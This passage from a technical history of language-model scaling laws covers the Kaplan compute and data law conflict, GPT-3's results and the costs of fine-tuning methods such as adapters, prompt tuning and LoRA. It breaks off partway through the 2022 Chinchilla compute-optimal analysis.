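Their laws could not all hold even before that. Compute-efficient training adds data slowly, as C^0.27, and under the data law loss falls with data only as D^−0.095, so loss can fall no faster than C^−0.026. But the compute law predicts a faster fall, C^−0.050. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

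| Compute (PF-days) | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The same problem appears in the rule for overfitting. To keep the overfitting penalty constant, data should grow with model size as N^0.74, or with compute as about C^0.54. In compute-efficient training, data grows with only half that compute exponent, so the model would eventually overfit even though no text is repeated.

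Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The round numbers are also not quite consistent with each other, as the constants behind the table give about 250 billion tokens at the crossing. The crossing is sensitive to the compute exponent. If the exponent is 0.048 instead of 0.050, with the loss at 1 PF-day unchanged, the crossing moves from about 11,000 PF-days to 26,000. With 0.052 it moves to 5,500.

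Most likely, at least one of the laws fails at or before this point. Kaplan and colleagues also made the bolder conjecture that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, and transformers would have reached their best possible performance.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in image models and suggested a less dramatic explanation, though they did not claim to know it was right. A model that goes through its data once does worse than the data law allows, because it doesn't learn everything it could from a single pass. Larger models learn more from that pass, so part of the compute law's steepness would come from larger models closing this gap. They can only do so until a model learns as much from one pass as it would from several. From then on,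 the loss would follow the data law, and the best balance between model size and data would change.

Their explanation has held up better than the conjecture, because the balance between model size and data was the weak point. If data grows as C^0.50, as in the 2022 correction, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, and the contradiction almost disappears. Training runs have since passed 10^4 PF-days.

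### GPT-3 as a test

In January 2020 the crossing looked far off. The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and a full-length training run for one used about 14 PF-days of compute. In May, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 3,640 PF-days. It was within a factor of six of the crossing in size and a factor of three in compute.

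*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* presents GPT-3 partly as a test of the scaling laws. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and added six tiny ones to the chart of loss against compute, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The paper cites the 2020 analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. One of the eight, with roughly 3 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million. OpenAI did not follow the formula exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, and 100 to 170 billion tokens.

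The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude in compute, with only a slight departure, if any, according to the paper. The January law predicts a loss of about 1.78 for GPT-3 after adjusting for its batch size, and the trend line for the new runs, 2.57 × C^−0.048, gives 1.73. The two values are close, considering that GPT-3 used a different mix of text and a context twice as long.

GPT-3 was a success for the laws, but a weak test of whether the curve would bend. A curve with a floor of 1 nat that matches the January law in height and slope at 14 PF-days predicts a loss of 1.83 for GPT-3. That is only 3% above the pure power law, and the difference in text and context could hide a gap of that size. GPT-3 is more informative about the entropy conjecture. Its trend line had already reached 1.73, close to the conjectured entropy of 1.7, without clearly flattening. If the entropy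 of this text were 1.7, the bend should have been obvious by then, so the true entropy is probably lower. But the crossing point is uncertain enough that this does not refute the conjecture in general.

The paper also addressed the worry that a lower loss might come from learning irrelevant details of the training text. One test was LAMBADA, in which a model reads a passage and predicts the last word. Critics had pointed out that doubling model size had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points on it, and argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples, 8 points above the previous best, and 86% when the prompt included a few solved examples. Part of LAMBADA had leaked into the training data, though OpenAI's analysis found little effect. Results on other tests were mixed: with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned system on one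 set of trivia questions, 71% to 68%, but scored only 30% on Natural Questions, where the best fine-tuned system scored 44.5%.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained the same type of transformer on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case, the loss followed a power law, usually with a visible floor. This suggests that the power law did not come from some peculiarity of English web text.

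| Data | Exponent for parameters | Irreducible loss | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | none found | C^0.73 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 2.64 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.28 | C^0.69 |

Comparing the exponents across rows shows that language models improve unusually slowly with size. The floors cannot be compared this way because they are in nats per token, and a token means something different in each row.

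The last column surprised Henighan and colleagues most, because they had not expected the best model size to grow at nearly the same rate, about C^0.7, for such different data. This looked like strong support for putting most new compute into larger models. But a shared bias could explain part of the agreement, since the language figure came from Kaplan and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Henighan's and worked in much the same way.

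The mathematics result shows that a fitted floor can differ from the true entropy of the data. Each question determines its correct answer, so the true entropy of the answers is zero, yet the fit against model size gives a floor of 0.28 and the fit against compute gives 0.14. Henighan and colleagues also tested the models on problems harder than any in training. Larger models did better, but models of different sizes with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well, so size helped only by lowering that loss.

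### The scaling hypothesis and its doubters

The laws predict loss, but not whether a low enough loss amounts to intelligence. The best-known argument that it does is Branwen's (2020) essay *The scaling hypothesis*, first posted on the day the GPT-3 paper appeared. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks in the data. Branwen attributes a weaker form to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

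The argument is based on how a model's loss falls as it learns. A model first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together, and each of these lowers the loss a lot. The remaining skills are harder to learn and lower it less. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Choosing the right pronoun every time instead of guessing lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen estimates that models are more than 0.4 bits behind. Closing that gap would take whatever abilities people use to predict text, including causal reasoning and an understanding of other people's motives. A model that closed it could replace a person in any writing job.

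Branwen had doubts about this too. The argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training would ever reach that loss. Reaching it might take more text than exists, or models might go on absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, because Branwen had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters and they had not.

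The essay extends the GPT-3 trend line to a thousand times the compute and gets a loss of 1.24, well below the 1.7 at which Kaplan and colleagues thought progress might stop. It also overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 by mixing up units. It says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter.

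In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalls that people were generally disappointed at the time because a model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. But *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which several participants expected the trends to continue for models much larger than GPT-3.

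A more interesting objection comes from the online essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, which accepts the laws entirely and lists continued loss scaling as the first step of the enthusiasts' argument. Its author expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but thought that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more reliably, but this would have little effect. The disagreement was about what a lower loss would enable models to do, so measuring the loss could not settle it.

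*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models, and noted that the scaling laws for loss do not directly predict benchmark performance. Branwen went further in a discussion titled *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, calling scores on individual tasks wildly jumpy and guessing that the smooth loss curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. If so, extending the curve predicts the average well but gives almost no indication of which ability will come next.

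### Why a power law, and how far?

A theory of the power law might show where it ends. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) made the first serious attempt at one in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, but the lists that occur in practice may lie on a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions, d. If the network divides this surface into cells and fits a straight-line approximation in each, then with N parameters it can form about N cells, each of width N^(−1/d). The error within a cell grows as the square of its width, and the loss as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d), which is slower when d is larger.

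This worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where Sharma and Kaplan could set d themselves, but less well for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, and they measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model, which would imply an exponent of 0.044 or less. The mismatch is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent when the data has extra structure, but then the theory does not really predict the exponent for language. Under the theory, the logarithm of the largest model that still follows the law should grow in proportion to d, which helps explain why the trend for language is so long but gives no number for where it stops. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the approach to data as well as parameters, and finds that changing the input data strongly affects the exponents, while merging image categories into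 broader ones does not affect them.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a picture much closer to Branwen's. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the skills not yet learned after the first n add a loss proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above its floor falls as N^−α.

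Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check that this can happen. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, while the total loss fell smoothly. In real language models, a few tokens became predictable all at once as the models grew, but most improved at several different sizes, which suggests that predicting them draws on many skills. The theory also predicts that the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for parameters. The 2020 laws don't fit this prediction. An exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues assume an endless list of skills, so in their theory the power law continues forever above its floor. A finite list would end the power law, but nobody knows how long the list is.

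The theory that comes closest to naming an end point is by Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They analysed a simplified learner whose data comes from a hidden space of features, some varying a great deal and others progressively less, following a power law. The loss then follows a power law too, for as long as the hidden space is much larger than both the model and the dataset. Once either outgrows it, the loss behaves differently and reaches a plateau. In their equations the size of this space is a number they choose. For real text it is unknown, and they note that experiments on language models had not shown the new behaviour. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, analyse a related learner but assume that the features continue without end, which removes the limit by assumption. (Their formula also seems to have an exponent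 upside down. They say that a larger β makes the features fall off faster, and as written it makes them fall off more slowly.)

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) tries to explain the scaling laws by properties of language itself. It starts from the old observation that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Given some further assumptions, the number of distinct words in a text then grows as a power of its length, the entropy of long passages also follows a power law, and the scaling laws follow from the power law for entropy. The question then becomes why the entropy of language behaves this way.

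Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present the first theory that can calculate the data law's exponent for a real language model from measurements of its training text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. A formula with no adjustable constants converts these measurements into an exponent, which closely matched experiments with two kinds of transformer on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of simple stories. The theory covers only models limited by data. There is still no comparable derivation of the exponent for parameters, on which the advice to build larger models mostly rested.

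## What larger models did to the cost of fine-tuning, 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Fine-tuning a model takes compute and memory during training, storage for each tuned copy, and more compute to run the result. All four grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, N.

| Cost | Amount | For GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training arithmetic, per token | 6N operations | 1.05×10^12 |
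| Training memory | about 16N bytes | 2.8 TB |
| Storage, per tuned copy | 2N bytes | 350 GB |
| Running arithmetic, per token | 2N operations | 3.5×10^11 |

As models get larger, the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning grow at the same rate, but memory became a problem first. A group with half as many GPUs can do the same arithmetic in twice the time, but waiting does not help if the model does not fit in memory.

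### Arithmetic

The 6N rule covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so the compute needed to fine-tune on a given dataset grows in proportion to model size. Under the 2020 advice, with N growing as C^0.73, a tenfold rise in pretraining compute raises fine-tuning compute about five times, and a hundredfold rise raises it 29 times. Under the 2022 estimate of C^0.50, a tenfold rise in pretraining compute raises fine-tuning compute only about three times. Fine-tuning compute does shrink relative to pretraining compute, but that doesn't help a group that pays only for the fine-tuning.

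Fine-tuning a large model still takes little compute in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, takes 6 × 7×10^10 × 10^7 = 4.2×10^18 FLOP, about 0.05 PF-days. An A100 running at half its peak speed would finish in just under eight hours, and a newer chip that sustains 0.4×10^15 operations a second would take about three.

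Measured speeds for GPT-3 itself are lower but of the same order of magnitude. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned it at Microsoft on V100s, the generation of chip before the A100. Each chip processed 32.5 tokens a second. At that speed, 10 million tokens take about 85 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on a single chip if the model could fit on one.

Running the tuned model takes only the forward pass, at 2N operations per token, so at any model size its total arithmetic exceeds that of fine-tuning once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as the fine-tuning did. The energy use is small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* estimates that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. But running GPT-3 also requires keeping 350 GB of parameters loaded, which takes five 80 GB GPUs. Such hardware requirements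 seem to deter users even when the parameters are free. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion version, and suggested this was partly because the smaller model runs readily on a single GPU.

### Memory and the 16-byte rule

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated how much more for the usual method, which combines the Adam optimiser with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. An optimiser uses gradients to update a model's parameters, and a parameter's gradient is how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as that parameter changes. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each update.

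| Stored for each parameter | Precision | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, for the forward and backward passes | 16-bit | 2 |
| Its gradient | 16-bit | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

The precise copy is necessary because the updates are tiny. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so an update smaller than roughly one four-thousandth of the parameter would be lost to rounding.

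Many users of GPT-2 were puzzled that standard software could not train it on a GPU with 32 GB, since its 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 GB. Training needs 24 GB under the 16-byte rule, plus memory for the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. For GPT-2, a batch of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens each produces about 60 GB of activations. Discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Temporary buffers can take several more gigabytes, and free memory may be in fragments too small to use. Processing fewer passages at a time shrinks the activations further, but training still needs 16 bytes per parameter at any batch size.

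The next table compares the memory needed to fine-tune three models, excluding activations, with the 80 GB of an A100, the largest GPU memory available at the end of 2020. The last column gives the time to fine-tune on 10 million tokens if one A100 could hold the whole model.

| Parameters | Parameters alone | Full fine-tuning | 80 GB GPUs needed | Arithmetic on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB | 1 | 10 minutes |
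| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 | 8 hours |
| 175 billion | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 35 | 19 hours |

One such GPU could do the arithmetic for fine-tuning GPT-3 in a weekend, but it had about a thirty-fifth of the memory needed. The largest model it could fully fine-tune had fewer than 5 billion parameters.

In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for V100s with 32 GB each. They estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 with the best existing methods took more than 128 of these GPUs just to hold the model, although 16 had enough computing power to finish in a reasonable time. (They count 20 bytes per parameter because they also keep a 32-bit copy of each gradient.) At the speed that Hu and colleagues measured, 16 V100s would process 10 million tokens in a little over five hours. The largest models had grown more than 1,000-fold in three years, while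 the memory of a single GPU had grown only fivefold, from 16 GB to 80 GB.

Even OpenAI had to work around the limit, and Kaplan and colleagues replaced Adam with Adafactor, an optimiser that stores less, for their models above 1 billion parameters. For smaller organisations, the obstacle was the price of the hardware. Training a model of 10 billion parameters efficiently required a machine with 16 V100s, and *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) put the price of one at over $100,000.

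### Using memory outside the GPU

One response was to keep the training method the same but change where its data was stored. The original ZeRO system split the parameters, gradients and optimiser data across all the GPUs in a cluster. This let large laboratories train larger models, but it did not help anyone with a single GPU, because the total memory needed was still 16 bytes per parameter.

ZeRO-Offload used the computer's ordinary memory, which is much larger and cheaper than a GPU's. The forward and backward passes require computation proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the batch, so they have to stay on the GPU. The optimiser's update requires computation proportional only to the number of parameters, which an ordinary processor can handle. Ren and colleagues therefore moved the gradients, the running averages and the precise copy of the parameters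 off the GPU, leaving only the 16-bit parameters. They trained a model of 13 billion parameters on one V100, about ten times the previous limit. But at 2 bytes each, those parameters already take up 26 of the GPU's 32 GB, so a much larger model would not fit.

ZeRO-Infinity moved the parameters out too, onto solid-state disks if necessary, and brought them back to the GPU layer by layer. A machine with 16 V100s has about 0.5 TB of GPU memory, 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and 28 TB of disk. That is enough for a trillion parameters at 20 bytes each, and Rajbhandari and colleagues report fine-tuning a model of that size on one such machine. This made GPU memory much less of an obstacle to full fine-tuning, but a group still needed the 16 GPUs for speed, storage for every tuned copy, and access to a large model's parameters, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3.

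### Prompting as a substitute for fine-tuning

OpenAI proposed few-shot prompting as a way to skip fine-tuning. The user puts solved examples into the model's input, followed by the new problem, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives several reasons for preferring prompting to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, usually with thousands of labelled examples, which are hard to collect for many tasks. A large model trained on a narrow dataset may also learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. Saving hardware was not the main argument, but prompting does remove three of the four costs of fine-tuning. It needs no training arithmetic, no memory for gradients and no tuned copy, since one model can serve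 every task.

The fourth cost goes up, because the model has to process the examples again with every query. If the examples take up 1,900 tokens, processing them takes 2N × 1,900 operations per query, while fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes 6N × 10^7 operations once. N cancels, and the two totals are equal after about 16,000 queries. Prompting therefore takes less computation for a research group with a few hundred questions, but a busy service would use less by fine-tuning, unless it stores the model's intermediate results for the examples and reuses them.

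Prompting also gave much worse results than fine-tuning on many tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. It scored 92.0 against that system's 94.8 at choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about 330 million parameters, scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. By the 16-byte rule, fully fine-tuning BERT-Large takes about 5 GB of memory, so a group that already had a labelled dataset could nearly match GPT-3's prompted score using a modest GPU.

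Larger models made fine-tuning more expensive, but it still beat prompting when Hu and colleagues compared the two on GPT-3. On MultiNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, prompting scored 40.6% and fine-tuning 89.5%. Guessing would score about 33%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt contained only six examples. But fine-tuning also won by 85.4% to 69.0% on RTE, a similar two-way test for which the prompted score came from OpenAI's own paper.

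### Adapters

Parameters that stay frozen during fine-tuning need no gradients, running averages or higher-precision copies, so each takes 2 bytes of memory instead of 16. All tasks can also share them. The aim is therefore to freeze most of the model and train as few parameters as possible without losing quality.

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem before memory was the main concern. Its motivating example was a cloud service whose customers keep bringing new tasks, each of which would otherwise need its own copy of the model. The paper's method inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into the frozen network, two in each layer. An adapter compresses the d numbers that represent a token to a much smaller set of m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds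 it to the original. The adapters' parameters start close to zero, so the network initially behaves as it did without them. When the starting values were too large, training sometimes failed.

Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. In BERT-Large, where d is 1,024, an adapter with m = 64 has 132,160 parameters. The 48 adapters in its 24 layers have 6.3 million parameters in total, or about 2% of the model.

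On GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, adapters of the best size for each task scored 80.0 on average, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters. Storing the models for all nine tasks took 1.3 times the space of the original model, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning. On 17 further classification tasks, the gap was again 0.4 points. Training only the top layers, a simpler way to reduce the number of trained parameters, did slightly better than full fine-tuning on these 17 tasks, but it still changed about half the model on average. On GLUE, its scores fell steeply as fewer layers were trained.

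The drawback is that adapters slow the model down. They add very little arithmetic, but the GPU has to finish each one before it can start on the next part of the network. When Hu and colleagues timed a medium-sized GPT-2 on a single input of 128 tokens, adapters made it 21% to 30% slower, depending on the design. With 16 inputs of 256 tokens, the delay was only 5% to 8% because the larger batch made fuller use of the GPU. A chatbot answering one person at a time is much closer to the single-input test.

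### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained a prompt and kept the model's weights frozen. A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompt tuning puts a few extra embeddings in front of the input and adjusts them by gradient descent, so unlike the embeddings in an ordinary prompt, they don't have to match real tokens.

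A trained prompt takes up a tiny fraction of the storage that a tuned copy of the model does. Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a family of Google models. The largest has 11 billion parameters, and each tuned copy takes up 42 GiB. A trained prompt of five embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers, has 20,480 parameters. Because the network is the same for every task, a service can also process different customers' tasks together in one batch, each with its own prompt.

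On SuperGLUE, prompt tuning was clearly worse than full fine-tuning for the smaller T5 models, but the gap narrowed with size and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with a prompt of a single embedding and with random starting values, both of which hurt the smaller models considerably. Prompt tuning also easily beat few-shot prompting. A prompt-tuned T5 model scored higher than GPT-3 with examples in its input, although GPT-3 was over 220 times as large.

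This suggested that larger models would need less and less tuning. But the result came from one family of models and one set of tests, and Hu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 do not fit it well. They tried a closely related method, also based on trained embeddings in the input, on a model 16 times as large as the largest T5. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, the method scored 63.1%, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. They found such methods difficult to optimise, and performance dropped when they used more than 256 extra embeddings. Size seems to be enough to close the gap on tests where the model mostly has to choose between a few answers, but not on every task.

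Prompt tuning had other drawbacks. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in a text, which suited the method badly, so Lester and colleagues first trained the models for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number, to continue text instead. This only has to be done once per model, and the largest model did reasonably well without it. The extra embeddings also take up room in the input and make the model slower to run, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes as a disadvantage of all methods of this kind. Training the prompt still requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole frozen network, so it takes a lot of computation even when very few parameters are trained.

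### LoRA

Hu and colleagues wanted a method that trained few parameters and left the finished model as fast as before. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning needs only a small number of independent adjustments, even in a very large model, so they guessed that the change to each weight matrix could be similarly simple.

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large matrices. Such a matrix, W₀, multiplies a list of numbers x to give W₀x. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W₀. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W₀ and learns a separate correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

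W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 8. A compresses the input x to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers, which the model adds to W₀x. At the start of training, A is random and B is zero, so the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original.

In GPT-3, d and k are both 12,288 for the matrices that LoRA changes, so each matrix has 151 million entries. With r = 4, A and B have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together. Hu and colleagues usually applied LoRA to two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which adds 196,608 trainable parameters to a layer of about 1.8 billion. The total across all 96 layers is 18.9 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's size.

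The compression resembles an adapter's, but LoRA has no nonlinear step and works alongside the existing matrix instead of after it. After training, the user can therefore multiply B by A, add the result to W₀ and discard the two thin matrices. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. To switch to another task, the user subtracts BA and adds a different correction. However, a merged model can handle only one task at a time, so a service that mixes tasks in a batch has to keep the corrections separate and accept some delay.

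For GPT-3, the file a user has to save for each task shrank from 350 GB to about 35 MB. A hundred tuned versions would take up 354 GB, including the shared original, instead of 35 TB.

The saving in training memory was large but less dramatic. Hu and colleagues report a fall from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about a factor of three. Their starting figure is only about 7 bytes per parameter, so they presumably compared LoRA with a more economical set-up than the one behind the 16-byte rule. That rule gives 2.8 TB, which would make the saving a factor of eight. The frozen parameters alone take up 350 GB at 2 bytes each, so the reported figure appears to leave out the activations.

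LoRA saved the least on arithmetic. The error signal still has to travel back through every layer, so LoRA avoids only the 2N operations per token that compute gradients for the frozen parameters, out of the usual 6N. That would cut training time by a third. The measured cut was about a quarter, with each V100 processing 43.1 tokens a second instead of 32.5. The difference may come from recomputing activations, which adds 2N operations per token to both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA would then use 6N operations instead of 8N, which is a saving of a quarter.

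Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with the alternatives on GPT-3, using WikiSQL, MultiNLI and SAMSum, a test of summarising conversations. The WikiSQL and MultiNLI scores are percentages of correct answers, and the SAMSum score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
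| Trained input embeddings | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on WikiSQL, where results varied by about half a point between runs, and beat it on the other two. Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, so when it scores two points lower, the likely reasons are overfitting or poorly chosen settings. The results therefore don't show that LoRA is generally better. Adapters did nearly as well as LoRA, which suggests that LoRA's main advantage over them was speed. Later researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a much wider range of tasks and dataset sizes.

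The most surprising result was how small the rank could be. With both attention matrices in use, a rank of 1 scored 73.4% on WikiSQL and a rank of 64 scored 73.5%. To explain this, Hu and colleagues compared the learned correction with the original matrix in one of GPT-3's middle layers. The correction mostly strengthened directions that were present but weak in the original, and with a rank of 4 it was about 20 times as strong as the original in those directions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. It also suggests that a low rank should fail on tasks that require abilities the model did not acquire then. Hu and colleagues expected, for example, that retraining the whole model would do better on a task in a language that was not part of the pretraining.

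LoRA became very popular. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) described the number of papers about it as growing exponentially. But even with LoRA, GPT-3 was still too large to fine-tune on a single GPU. The frozen parameters alone needed five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, until researchers found ways to fine-tune models whose frozen parameters take up 4 bits each instead of 16.

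## The Chinchilla correction of 2022 and why the two papers disagreed

LoRA and similar methods made large models cheaper to fine-tune without making them smaller. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the models could have been much smaller from the start. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got a different answer.

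Developers at the time trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. These included GPT-3 and Gopher, DeepMind's largest model, which had 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that all three models were too large for the compute used to train them.

### Three estimates of the best model size

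Hoffmann et al. trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

In one method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and lowered the learning rate over the planned length of each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss.

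In another method, the Chinchilla paper kept compute fixed. For each of nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP, it trained models of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. Plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget. Loss is higher to the left of the lowest point because the models are too small, and to the right because they have seen too little text. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to each curve gives the best model size for that budget.

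The last method fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

| Method | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Equal-compute curves | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times |

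If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at a little over 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion. With D = 20N, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For GPT-3's compute, this gives 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. For Gopher's compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76×10^23 FLOP, it gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2020 formula gives roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters for Gopher's budget.

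Equal-compute curves for another web text dataset and for computer code led to similar conclusions. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommended model sizes directly at 10^21 FLOP, and theirs was clearly better.

### The additive formula and the optimal split

The fitted formula has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the same form in 2019.

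The best split follows from the formula in a few steps. If compute is fixed, making the model 1% larger means training on 1% fewer tokens. The parameter penalty then shrinks by α percent and the data penalty grows by β percent. At the best size the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

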